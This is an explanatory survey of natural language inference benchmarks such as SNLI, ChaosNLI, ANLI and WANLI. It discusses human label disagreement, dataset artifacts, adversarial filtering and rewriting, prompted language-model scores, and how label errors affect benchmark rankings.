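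Nie and colleagues tested nine models, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa, on ChaosNLI's SNLI and MultiNLI pairs. Accuracy was around 90% on the pairs with the lowest label entropy and around 50% on those with the highest. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because when people split almost evenly, the most common label depends partly on chance and no model can predict it reliably.

A model could still match people on such a pair by dividing its probability between the labels in the same proportions. To measure how closely models do this, Nie and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's probabilities *p* and the proportions of human labels *q*:

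JSD = √( ½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*) )

Here *m* is the average of the two distributions, and KL(*p* ‖ *m*) is the average extra surprise for someone who expects *m* when outcomes follow *p*. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical.

| Compared with ChaosNLI's human labels | SNLI pairs | MultiNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A separate group of 100 people | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Closest of the nine models | 0.22 | 0.31 |
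| Equal probability for every label | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The two groups of people gave very similar label distributions, so the disagreement is stable. The models' distributions were much further from the human one. On MultiNLI, assigning a probability of one third to each label came closer to the human distribution than any model did. Higher accuracy didn't always bring a model closer, since RoBERTa-large was the most accurate model on MultiNLI but not the closest to people.

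Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had found the same problem with BERT, even on pairs where it predicted the most common human label. They noticed that its probabilities seemed to reflect its confidence on a dataset as a whole more than its uncertainty about a particular pair. On SNLI, it usually put nearly all the probability on one label.

The probabilities that models from the mid-2020s assign to labels still differ from the distribution of human labels. Riedler and colleagues tested 13 open models that process both text and images, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They prompted the models without solved examples and compared the models' label probabilities with the five new human labels for each of their 225 SNLI pairs. The best models predicted the most common human label for 91% of the pairs. The researchers measured fit by total variation distance, the amount of probability one would have to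 move to turn one distribution into the other. If three annotators choose neutral and two choose entailment, and the model gives neutral 0.95 and entailment 0.05, the distance is 0.35. The average distance ranged from 0.185 for the best model to 0.337 for the worst.

Some of that distance comes from having only five labels per pair. If 80% of people would choose one label and 20% another, even a model with these probabilities would be off by an average of 0.13, because five votes often differ from the true proportions. The weak correlation between the models' uncertainty and the annotators' is better evidence that something is missing. Its median was 0.235 across models and two measures of human uncertainty. The models may have had an advantage in accuracy, because SNLI's original label was neutral for every pair. They are also fairly small, so stronger systems might do better.

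*A Simple Hash-Based Early Exiting Approach For Language Understanding and Generation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2022) trained BERT to predict annotator disagreement directly. The data were 1,119 SNLI pairs without a majority label and 1,119 with one. After training on 1,238 of these pairs, BERT could tell the two groups apart in the rest with about 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The text may contain better clues that BERT couldn't learn from so few pairs, but they can't be as obvious as the clues to the labels themselves.

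### Negation in a selected sample

Negation is a plausible source of disagreement. Replacing a word with a more general one often keeps a sentence true, as when "a dog is barking" becomes "an animal is barking". Semanticists call such positions upward monotone. Negation reverses the direction. If no dog is barking, no puppy is, but some other animal might be. "Few" and "without" have a similar effect, and replacing the noun after "most" with a more general or more specific one may make a true sentence false. Readers who lose track of the direction may choose a different label from those who don't.

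Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain*, used a program to find such words, called operators below, in the hypotheses of ChaosNLI's SNLI and MultiNLI pairs. It found them in 555 of 3,113. Choi compared the label entropy of the two groups with Cliff's delta:

δ = P(*x* > *y*) − P(*x* < *y*)

Here *x* is the entropy of a random pair without an operator and *y* is the entropy of a random pair with one. The result was −0.284. Ignoring ties, the pair without an operator has the lower entropy in about 64% of comparisons. Pairs with operators thus tend to have slightly more disagreement, but operators explain only 3% to 4% of the variation in entropy between pairs. A statistical model with 20 grammatical features still explained only 5%.

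Choi also found that the size of the effect is uncertain. In a hand check of 300 hypotheses, about one in nine of those thought to contain an operator did not. In one, for example, "little" describes children. If such errors were concentrated where they would most distort the estimate, the true effect could be negligible.

Combining the two datasets also inflates the figure. MultiNLI pairs in ChaosNLI have about a quarter of a bit more entropy than SNLI pairs, whatever words they contain, and Choi's counts imply that 89% of the pairs with operators come from MultiNLI, compared with 43% of the pairs without them. With the dataset held constant, an operator adds only 0.03 to 0.04 bits. SNLI had too few pairs with operators to test separately.

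In a second study, Choi (2026), in *Selection Shapes the Boundary*, repeated the comparison on the full development sets, using the same program but measuring agreement by the original five votes. Choi predicted in advance that pairs with operators would again show less agreement. Negative values mean this in every row of the table:

| Sample | Measure of agreement | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|---|
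| ChaosNLI's SNLI and MultiNLI pairs | entropy of 100 labels | −0.284 |
| SNLI, full development set | five votes | +0.032 (not significant) |
| MultiNLI, matched development set | five votes | +0.045 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched development set | five votes | +0.059 |

Contrary to the prediction, the effect disappeared in SNLI, and in MultiNLI it was significant in the opposite direction, though very small. The effect sizes in the first row aren't directly comparable with those in the other rows because the measures differ.

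Choi's main explanation is that ChaosNLI selected pairs with a three-of-five vote. Such a vote can come from a pair that divides people or from a clear pair on which two annotators made mistakes. A comparison within ChaosNLI can therefore show which of these close-vote pairs are truly disputed, but not which pairs in SNLI tend to get a close vote. In the full datasets, operators don't make a close vote more likely. In matched MultiNLI, they occur in 31% of hypotheses with a three-of-five vote and 35% of those with a unanimous vote.

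Selection may not be the whole explanation, because the studies used different measures and the first mixed two datasets. But a pattern found in ChaosNLI can't be assumed to hold for SNLI. Nor can the average entropy of 0.80 bits or the distances between models and people, since they describe only pairs with a three-of-five vote.

### Seeing the photo

Seeing the photo behind a premise might settle some of the disagreement. Riedler and colleagues tested this by having the same five annotators judge each hypothesis twice, first against the caption and later against the photo. The number of pairs with each pattern of votes was as follows:

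| Votes | Caption | Photo |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 105 | 92 |
| 4–1 | 68 | 68 |
| 3–2 | 39 | 46 |
| 3–1–1 | 9 | 11 |
| 2–2–1 | 4 | 8 |

The photos didn't reduce disagreement overall. Average label entropy was 0.47 bits with captions and 0.54 with photos, a difference that could be due to chance. But individual pairs changed a great deal. Entropy fell for 63 pairs, rose for 85 and stayed the same for 77. Riedler and colleagues explain that a photo can supply a missing fact but also shows more things that people can interpret differently.

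The majority label changed for 51% of the pairs, but this sample was selected too. All the pairs were originally labelled neutral, and the researchers chose them so that earlier labels for the photos were split evenly among entailment, neutral and contradiction. Label changes are therefore much more common in this sample than they would be in SNLI as a whole.

The annotators also explained each answer. Riedler and colleagues took the examples where the pattern of disagreement had changed and compared 850 pairs of explanations, each pair written by one person about the same hypothesis. In 157 pairs, the person kept the same label but gave a different reason.

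## Filtered, rewritten and adversarial data

If leftover clues make SNLI easy, a version without them should be harder for models that rely on them and no harder for people. Researchers have tried to build such data in four ways: deleting predictable pairs, rewriting pairs by hand, paying people to write pairs that fool a model, and having a language model write pairs that people then check. Models at the time scored much lower on all four. Lower scores can mean that the data requires more inference, but they can also result from wrong labels or from targeting one model's weaknesses.

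### Deleting the predictable pairs

The simplest approach is to delete the pairs whose labels a model can guess. Gururangan and colleagues warned in 2018 that this can create new clues. If someone deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a clue for those labels. Deletion also removes genuine inferences. The researchers suggested balancing clues across the labels instead.

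AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, partly avoids the first problem by deleting in many small rounds. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI as follows:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa-large on a random 10% of the training pairs and set those pairs aside. Use the network to turn every other pair into a list of numbers.
2. Train a simple linear classifier on the lists for 50,000 randomly chosen pairs, and let it predict the labels of the rest. Do this 64 times with different random choices.
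3. Give each pair a predictability score, the share of these predictions that were right. A pair with 45 right out of 50 scores 0.9.
4. Delete the 10,000 pairs with the highest scores, but spare any pair that scores below 0.75.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the remaining pairs until fewer than 10,000 reach 0.75.

If an early round turns "no" into a clue for neutral, the neutral pairs containing it become predictable, and a later round can delete them too. About 92,000 training pairs survive roughly 40 rounds. The table gives accuracy on the development set, before and after filtering:

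| | All of SNLI | Random 92,000 training pairs | Filtered SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 88.7% | 86.0% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| Individual annotators | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

RoBERTa loses 30 points, only about four of them because of having less training data. Le Bras and colleagues conclude that ordinary SNLI scores overestimate what models can do. But the filter only detects that a pair's label is unpredictable, which may be because the label is wrong.

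The annotators' drop of 10 points is a first estimate of how much doubtful labels contribute, but it is probably too low. A gold label needs three of five votes, so the annotators' agreement with it can't fall below 60%, even if every pair was decided three to two. A model could get all of those pairs wrong. At a rough estimate, at most half of the 30 points comes from lost clues and from inferences that people find easy and RoBERTa doesn't.

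The filtered training set may be worse, since most of its labels never went through a vote. If 6% to 9% of SNLI's training labels are wrong or disputable and the filter kept all of them, they would make up between a third and a half of the 92,000 remaining examples. The true share is presumably lower, because a classifier can still predict a disputable label.

Le Bras and colleagues print six pairs that survived filtering as examples of subtler meaning, but the labels of at least two look doubtful. In one, an older gentleman speaks at a podium, and "A man giving a speech" is labeled neutral. In another, a child kicks a soccer ball toward the goal, and "A player passing the ball" is labeled a contradiction. The deleted pairs contain many familiar clues; one describes a woman preparing to sleep on a treadmill.

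The evidence for AFLite is stronger on artificial data. Le Bras and colleagues planted clues in 75% of a set of points that only a curved boundary can separate properly. In one version, filtering cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, while the accuracy of a classifier that can learn curved boundaries fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. This shows that AFLite can remove clues while keeping the problem solvable. It also removed most of the points whose labels the researchers had deliberately flipped, presumably because the planted clues matched the flipped labels. In SNLI, by contrast, the wording of a mislabeled pair usually suggests a different label from the one it was given.

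Some clues also remain in SNLI after filtering. A RoBERTa model given only the hypothesis still scores 48.5%, although part of that score may come from the label mix, since the filter leaves many more neutral pairs than contradictions.

Le Bras and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on a larger filtered set of 182,000 pairs and tested it on other data. Training on this set instead of all of SNLI raised accuracy on the non-entailed pairs in HANS, a test of misleading word overlap, from 88% to 94% for lexical overlap, from 28% to 46% for subsequences and from 22% to 39% for constituents. Training on a random set of the same size gave lower accuracy than either. But a model that answers "entailment" less often would also gain on these pairs, and the filter had removed many entailments with high overlap. On seven other categories of test examples, the changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.7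 points to a gain of 2.1.

### Rewriting pairs by hand

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, balanced the clues instead of deleting them. They gave crowd workers 2,500 SNLI pairs and asked for the smallest edits that would change the label. For each pair, workers rewrote the premise twice, once for each of the other two labels, and then did the same with the hypothesis. Three other workers checked every revision, and the researchers settled any disagreements and dropped about 9% of the data.

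One original premise describes an exhausted woman riding her bicycle in a competition, and the hypothesis, "A tall person on a bike", is neutral. A worker edited the premise to say the competition was "for people above 7 ft", which made the pair an entailment even though "tall" is one of SNLI's best clues for neutral.

The first three rows below are for BERT, and the last is for an LSTM that saw only hypotheses:

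| Training data | Original pairs | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 SNLI pairs | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |
| 8,300 SNLI pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 original and revised pairs | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 SNLI hypotheses | 69.0% | 15.4% | 53.2% |

The 15.4% follows from the design. Each hypothesis occurs twice among the revised premises, with the two labels it didn't have originally. When the LSTM predicts the original label, as it does 69% of the time, it gets both revised pairs wrong. Otherwise it gets one of the two right, so its expected accuracy is half of 31%, or 15.5%.

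Testing on the revised premises alone therefore penalizes every use of the hypothesis, as the Hard subset does. Adding the original pair makes the test fairer, because each hypothesis then appears in a triple, once with each label, and a hypothesis-only model must score exactly one third. BERT's accuracy on these triples, calculated from the corresponding average of the table's columns, is 66% after training on all of SNLI and 56% after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs. After training on 8,300 original and revised pairs it is 68%, slightly higher than with all of SNLI, which has sixty times as much data.

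Rewriting hypotheses worked less well. The LSTM still labeled 53.2% of them correctly, so workers must have returned to their old writing habits. "No" was among the words they inserted most often when turning an entailment into a contradiction, and "there" and "people" were common insertions when they turned a contradiction into an entailment. Some revised labels are also debatable. In one premise, a man is walking away from his friend, and the hypothesis that he "was walking to meet a friend" is labeled a contradiction, though he may be going to meet a different friend.

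In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested whether training on the revisions helps on unrevised data. They trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 original and revised pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 originals alone. On MultiNLI, the model trained on the original and revised pairs did better than the one trained on the originals alone, but no better than the one trained on ordinary pairs. The two larger training sets also led to about equal performance on most sets of specially constructed test examples.

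Models trained with the revisions did worse than models trained on the 1,700 originals alone on one of those sets, which adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. This introduces a negation but leaves the label unchanged. Huang and colleagues suspect that the revisions had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. They also found less varied wording in the data with revisions, which had 42,500 distinct four-word sequences against 60,200 in the ordinary pairs, as one would expect when workers change as little as possible.

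MultiNLI may understate the benefit, because its hypotheses contain some of the same clues as SNLI's, and a model that stops using them scores lower on it. That wouldn't explain the lack of gains on the constructed examples. Huang and colleagues conclude that if an edit takes as long as writing a new pair, crowdsourced revisions have no obvious value as training data, though they still see value in them for testing.

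### Writing to fool a model

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built the ANLI dataset by asking people to write examples that a model would get wrong. A worker sees a passage of several sentences and a label, writes a hypothesis that fits the label, and immediately sees the model's prediction. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. If the model is wrong, two other people check the label, and if they disagree, a third decides. The test sets contain only pairs that the model got wrong and that passed this check. The training data also includes pairs the model labelled correctly.

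After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new pairs. In the second round they added FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in the form of inference pairs.

| Round | Opponent | Passages | Training pairs | Hypotheses that fooled it and passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI | Wikipedia | 16,946 | 18.3% |
| 2 | RoBERTa, trained also on FEVER and round 1 | Wikipedia | 45,460 | 8.1% |
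| 3 | RoBERTa, trained also on round 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others | 100,459 | 8.6% |

The next table shows test accuracy. "All" means SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and the three rounds of ANLI.

| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI and MultiNLI | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 91.3% |
| RoBERTa, SNLI and MultiNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 92.6% |
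| BERT, all | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% | 90.4% |
| XLNet, all | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% | 91.8% |
| RoBERTa, all | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 92.6% |
| RoBERTa, all, hypothesis only | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% | 71.4% |

BERT scores zero on the first test set because that set consists of BERT's own errors. RoBERTa, trained on the same data, gets almost half of it right. In the two rounds aimed at RoBERTa, BERT does better than RoBERTa when both are trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, although RoBERTa does better on SNLI and MultiNLI themselves. XLNet also does better than RoBERTa in these rounds. So an ANLI score partly reflects how much a model resembles the one the workers were trying to fool.

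*WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022), which proposes a rival method, also cites earlier studies that found adversarial data reduces variety and doesn't improve results on ordinary test sets. It adds that many ANLI pairs test something other than inference. When an expert sorted 500 pairs from each round, an average of 58% needed outside knowledge or additional facts.

This last objection also applies to SNLI, since many of its pairs require common sense, but ANLI requires more specific facts. One passage mentions a 2004 horror film and the 1978 film it remakes, both called *Toolbox Murders*. The hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old, and the gold label is entailment. The label was right in 2019, when the worker wrote the pair, but is now wrong because the films are older.

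ANLI's hypotheses also contain clues to the label. A RoBERTa trained only on the hypotheses of SNLI and MultiNLI gets about a third or less of the examples right in every round, so the clues in those datasets don't help on ANLI. But in rounds 2 and 3, a RoBERTa trained on ANLI's hypotheses as well comes within three points of the full model, which is also given the premises. Nie and colleagues conclude that these rounds are too difficult for the model to use the premise. That may be true, but most of RoBERTa's improvement over guessing in these rounds could have come from clues in the hypothesis.

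Training on ANLI seems to teach models mainly what its writers wrote about. Numbers, often dates and ages, played a role in 38% of the first-round pairs that the expert sorted. Adding ANLI to RoBERTa's training data raised its accuracy from 62.1% to 80.6% on a separate test of numerical reasoning, but only from 84.5% to 84.7% on SNLI's Hard subset.

ANLI's labels don't seem less clear to people than SNLI's. People who checked the pairs agreed with the writer's label 84% to 86% of the time, depending on the round, compared with 86% for SNLI. The expert considered only 3% to 4% of the pairs ambiguous or debatable. On the filtered SNLI, by contrast, agreement fell by 10 points.

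### Machine writing with human review

WANLI starts from MultiNLI. Liu and colleagues drew a data map with RoBERTa-large and took the most ambiguous quarter of the pairs. For each of these, they found the four pairs with the same label whose representations in the model were closest to its own. They gave all five to GPT-3 as examples and had it write new pairs of the same kind.

GPT-3 often reproduced the pattern of reasoning in the original pairs. One original pair links a 5% chance that a part has no defect to a 95% chance that it has one. GPT-3 wrote a similar pair, in which 1% of the seats were vacant and 99% were occupied.

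Liu and colleagues then kept the half of the new pairs on which RoBERTa's predictions varied most between stages of training. Two crowd workers labeled each remaining pair and could revise or discard it. The final dataset has 107,885 pairs, and workers revised only 3.5% of them.

RoBERTa-large did better on all eight outside test sets after training on WANLI than on MultiNLI, a dataset four times larger. Its score rose from 78.1% to 89.3% on HANS and from 32.4% to 41.1% on ANLI. Adding MultiNLI to WANLI mostly made the results worse. The three largest gains, of 11 to 29 points, were on test sets with only two labels, where a change in how readily the model answers "entailment" can have a large effect on the score. On the three sets with all three labels, the gains were between 2 and 9 points. The results are still good evidence that WANLI is useful training data.

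One weakness of WANLI as a test is that GPT-3 wrote the premises too, so they can contain clues to the label, which SNLI's premises can't. With balanced labels, where guessing would give 33%, a simple classifier gets 42.9% right from the premise alone. It gets 41.6% right from the hypothesis alone, less than the 49.6% for an equally large sample of MultiNLI.

The labels are the more serious weakness. When the two workers disagreed, Liu and colleagues chose one of their labels at random. The workers' kappa of 0.60 implies that they agreed on about 76% of the pairs, given how common each label is. If nobody can predict the random choices, even a model that always gives one of the workers' labels would average only about 88% accuracy. RoBERTa-large, trained on WANLI, scores 75.4%.

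Liu and colleagues found that many of these disagreements reflect real ambiguity. For example, if a premise says crime has dropped by "almost half", one worker may label "has not dropped by half" an entailment and another may label it a contradiction. Such pairs are interesting for studying how people read, but giving each one a single label at random adds noise to the data.

### Harder or better

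Testing newer models can show whether ANLI's difficulty was specific to BERT and RoBERTa. In 2026, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* tested eight language models on all three rounds of ANLI without giving them solved examples. The table compares four of them with RoBERTa models fine-tuned for each task. The RoBERTa model for ANLI was fine-tuned on data that included ANLI. The last two columns show what share of its margin over chance each model kept when its input had no nouns.

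| Model | MultiNLI | ANLI | Margin kept, MultiNLI | Margin kept, ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 56.1% | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 61.6% | 70% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 71.4% | 56% | 26% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 75.2% | 63% | 29% |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 77.9% | 43% | 38% |

Seven of the eight language models scored 10 to 37 points lower on ANLI than on MultiNLI. None of them existed when the workers wrote their hypotheses, so ANLI's difficulty doesn't come only from the quirks of two old models. Grok 4.7, the only one that reasoned before answering, did better on ANLI, though the researchers ran it on only 400 pairs per task. Its score of 77.9% is not far below the rate at which individual checkers agreed with the writers. Two years earlier, none of the six models that Madaan and colleagues tested exceeded 70% on the third round, but those models answered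 without reasoning first.

The last two columns suggest that ANLI depends more on what the sentences say than MultiNLI does. Without nouns, the seven models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% of their margin on MultiNLI but 14% to 29% on ANLI. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Replacing the text with graphs of the facts stated in it lowered scores by 1.9 points on SNLI and by 9 to 14 points on ANLI. Converting a long ANLI passage into a graph probably loses more information than converting an SNLI caption, so some of that difference may come from length.

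*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* used 316 new pairs, written by two other language models, to test whether clues explain the contrast between MultiNLI and ANLI. About half imitate MultiNLI, and the instructions for the rest ruled out the best-known clues in the hypothesis. Volunteers labeled the pairs without seeing the intended label, and the researchers dropped any pair on which a volunteer's label differed from it. All eight models kept more of their margin without nouns on the pairs that imitate MultiNLI than on the rest. The models can't have memorized any of these pairs, so clues are the more likely explanation.

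ANLI therefore seems to measure something that SNLI mostly misses, although part of that is factual knowledge and arithmetic with dates. It is less suited to comparing models when one of them resembles the models its writers tried to fool. The revised premises are a narrower test, but combining them with the original pairs makes clues in the hypothesis useless to any model, including future ones. The case for the filtered SNLI is much weaker, because annotators voted on the labels in its development set before the filter ran, and the filter then concentrated the pairs on which those votes were wrong or nearly split. WANLI's workers checked the pairs after the selection, but the pairs they disagreed on stayed in the test set. Both datasets would probably measure inference better if new annotators labeled the selected pairs and the researchers dropped those without a clear answer.

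## What an SNLI score shows about language understanding today

Most published SNLI scores come from the original data, not from filtered or rewritten versions. On that data, the best systems now match the gold labels more often than the annotators who helped set them.

### Current scores

The dataset's home page, the Stanford NLP Group's *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, lists nearly 70 test results. The best rose from 78.2% in 2015 to 93.1% in 2021, where the list ends. *First Train to Generate, then Generate to Train* (2024) later reached 94.7% by fine-tuning a model on SNLI and on extra pairs that another model had written. Aluguvelly (2026), in *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, measured the other scores in this table on the development sets:

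| Model | Method | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedSynT5, from *First Train to Generate* | fine-tuned | 94.7% | 92.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | fine-tuned | 93.1% | 90.6% |
| ELECTRA-small, 14 million parameters | fine-tuned | 89.1% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | prompted, no examples | 87.9% | 82.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | prompted, no examples | 66.7% | 65.6% |

Developers of large language models rarely report SNLI scores. In 2024, Madaan and colleagues found that the GPT-3 paper was the only major release paper to include an inference benchmark. Scores for prompted models therefore mostly come from research on other questions, often with older models. In *GIER* (2025), GPT-4.1 labeled 827 of 1,000 SNLI pairs correctly. In *MERGE* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B, given solved examples in the prompt, scored 74% to 76% on SNLI's development set.

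In November 2026, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* reported MultiNLI scores for eight newer language models. Qwen3.8-27B and two OLMo 3 models scored 88.8% to 89.3%, slightly above a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base. The other five scored between 67% and 82%.

These scores are a poor guide to general ability. OLMo 3 7B beats Grok 4.7 by 17 points on MultiNLI but trails it by 26 on ANLI, the dataset whose writers tried to fool a model. On new pairs written in MultiNLI's style, both models score 98.2%, so Grok 4.7 can evidently draw this kind of inference. Much of its deficit on MultiNLI therefore probably comes from disputed labels and unfamiliar conventions, such as how certain a hypothesis must be to count as entailed. The new pairs have no known label disputes, though they may also be easier in other ways.

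### Large language models on hard examples

Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Learn, Ground*, tested GPT-4o on a sample of SNLI's Hard subset, the pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. An image generator drew each premise, and GPT-4o labeled the hypotheses from the picture without reading the premise itself. It was considerably less accurate on 285 Hard hypotheses than on 276 Easy ones, as was a RoBERTa model that read the text.

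Some of GPT-4o's errors must come from the pictures, which often show whether something is true when the caption doesn't. In an earlier experiment with 100 SNLI premises, GPT-4o got 96% of contradictions right but only 37% of neutral pairs.

Ignatev and colleagues also ranked hypotheses by how many word sequences they share with the premise. This crude method worked better on the Hard sample than on the Easy one, so the Hard subset weakens the hypothesis-only shortcut but still lets models exploit overlap. A likely reason is that a hypothesis made by deleting words from the premise contains no words that hint at its label. A hypothesis-only model therefore often gets it wrong, but its overlap with the premise indicates the label.

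The closest comparison for a model that reads both sentences is on MultiNLI. OLMo 3 32B correctly labeled 93.6% of the pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier got right, and 87.4% of the rest. This 6-point gap is much smaller than DIIN's 21-point gap on SNLI in 2018, although clues in the hypothesis are also weaker in MultiNLI.

### One model, several scores

A prompted model's score depends heavily on the prompt. The six models that Madaan and colleagues tested did poorly on both SNLI and HANS without solved examples and much better with just one.

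Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, studied this effect on MultiNLI with five small instruction-following models. They tried up to 15 examples, drawn from ten random sets, and found no number that suited every model:

| Model | Best accuracy | Examples in the best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.9% | 15 |
| Phi-4-mini | 80.7% | 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 72.2% | 10 |
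| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.9% | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.4% | 1 |

When Phi-4-mini was given a single example, its predictions collapsed onto one label. With 15 examples, it did as well as Gemma 2, which has more than twice as many parameters.

An example's label can matter as much as the number of examples. Llama 3.1 8B predicted the three labels in almost exactly the right proportions when given one entailment example, but when given one neutral example instead, about 30% of its predictions would have had to change to match those proportions.

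Dikaios and colleagues also compare their result for Mistral 7B with two earlier ones. The three scores, 63.4%, about 67% and 72.2%, come from different prompts and from versions of the model with and without instruction training. A gap of a few points between two prompted models may therefore reflect how well the prompt suits each model.

### The ceiling

The 89.0% agreement rate in Bowman and colleagues' paper gives annotators an advantage when used as a measure of human performance on SNLI, because each annotator's own vote counts toward the gold label. Comparing each annotator with the other four removes this advantage.

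The 89.0% average agreement and the published vote shares imply that about 58% of validated pairs had a unanimous vote, 25% had four votes for one label, and 14% had three. Comparing each annotator with only the other four doesn't change agreement in the first two groups. On a three-to-two pair, however, the other four votes are tied for each annotator in the majority. If a tie counts as half a match, average agreement falls to about 85%.

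In the same votes, the hypothesis writer's intended label won for 91.2% of all validated pairs, or 93% of those that received a gold label. ChaosNLI's larger votes overturned the gold label for at least 3.8% of the development set, so a labeler who always chose the winner of the larger vote would match at most 96.2% of the gold labels there.

| Who answers | Approximate agreement with the vote |
|---|---|
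| One annotator, compared with the other four | 85% |
| One annotator, own vote included | 89% |
| The writer of the hypothesis | 93% |
| The majority of 100 people | 96% at most |

A model that scores well above 96% would probably be reproducing the annotators' mistakes. The best published score is 94.7%, which leaves little room for real improvement.

Predicting the majority is one way to score above 89% without understanding the sentences better than people do. Suppose 80% of people would label a pair neutral and 20% would call it entailment. The chance that at least three of five voters choose neutral is

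0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.94.

A model that always answers "neutral" on such pairs matches the majority vote 94% of the time. Because a new person answers "neutral" only 80% of the time, they match the vote about 76% of the time (0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.06).

A model can also score well by learning the writers' habits. Because the majority vote usually matches the writer's label, a model that always predicted the writer's label would score about 93%, the same as RoBERTa-large. Clues in the hypothesis can't explain all of that accuracy, since models given only the hypothesis reach about 70%. But a fine-tuned model can combine both strategies with real inference, and its accuracy doesn't show how much each contributes.

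Aluguvelly's experiments show that the total score can be misleading. Adding a slang expression such as "deadass" or "tbh" to the end of a hypothesis shouldn't change its label, but it lowered accuracy on SNLI by 1.6 points for GPT-4o-mini, 3.4 for RoBERTa-large and 8.9 for ELECTRA-small. ELECTRA-small had looked better than GPT-4o-mini because it scored slightly higher on the ordinary pairs, but it was 6 points behind on the pairs with slang. It often wrongly answered "contradiction" for these. Additional training on pairs with slang and emoji restored its accuracy, so the problem was unfamiliar words more than an inability to compare the sentences.

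### How wrong labels can reverse a ranking

Let *e* be the share of test labels that are wrong, *g* a model's accuracy on the correctly labeled pairs, and *m* how often it matches the wrong labels. Its score is then

(1 − *e*)*g* + *em*.

Suppose 400 of 10,000 test labels are wrong, about the share that ChaosNLI suggests. Model A is one point better than model B on the other 9,600 pairs, but B reproduces more of the mistakes:

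| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on 9,600 good labels | 95% (9,120) | 94% (9,024) |
| Matches with 400 wrong labels | 20% (80) | 50% (200) |
| Published score | 92.0% | 92.2% |

Wrong labels can make the better model rank second. If 4% of labels are wrong, a one-point lead on the correctly labeled examples disappears when the weaker model matches the wrong labels 24 points more often (0.96 / 0.04 = 24). If 2% are wrong, this takes a difference of 49 points.

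Differences this large do occur. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels in seven other benchmarks. One model that rates chatbot answers agreed with 78% of the wrong labels, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suspect that its developers trained it on overlapping data or tuned it too closely to the benchmarks.

To find the wrong labels, two curves were fitted to each item, one on the assumption that stronger models match the label more often than weaker ones, and the other on the assumption that they match it less often. An item was flagged if the second curve fitted better. A panel of language models judged that 81% of the flagged items had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others.

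This method needs only a record of which models got which items right, so researchers could apply it to SNLI. But it might miss labeling mistakes that are also common in the training pairs, because strong fine-tuned models will learn to repeat them and the labels will look correct.

### Four requirements for a benchmark

Bowman and Dahl (2021) set out four requirements for benchmarks in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* A good score should reflect real ability at the task, the labels should be reliable, the test should have enough statistical power to tell systems apart, and the benchmark should not reward biased systems.

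SNLI is weakest on the first requirement, validity. In *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, a model that reads graphs of the sentences reached 89.7% on SNLI. Without further training, it scored 28.5% to 33.0% on the three rounds of ANLI, no better than guessing. Training on ANLI raised those scores to 44.9% to 57.6% but lowered its SNLI score from 89.2% to 78.2%. Very little of what this model learned from SNLI carried over to ANLI, though ANLI is a deliberately harsh comparison.

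*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) argues that models match people on test data from a familiar source but are far behind on inference that draws on varied knowledge of words and the world. Its evidence comes from models such as BERT and Llama-2, and the gap has since narrowed. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, all eight language models scored 93% to 98% on new pairs written without the best-known clues.

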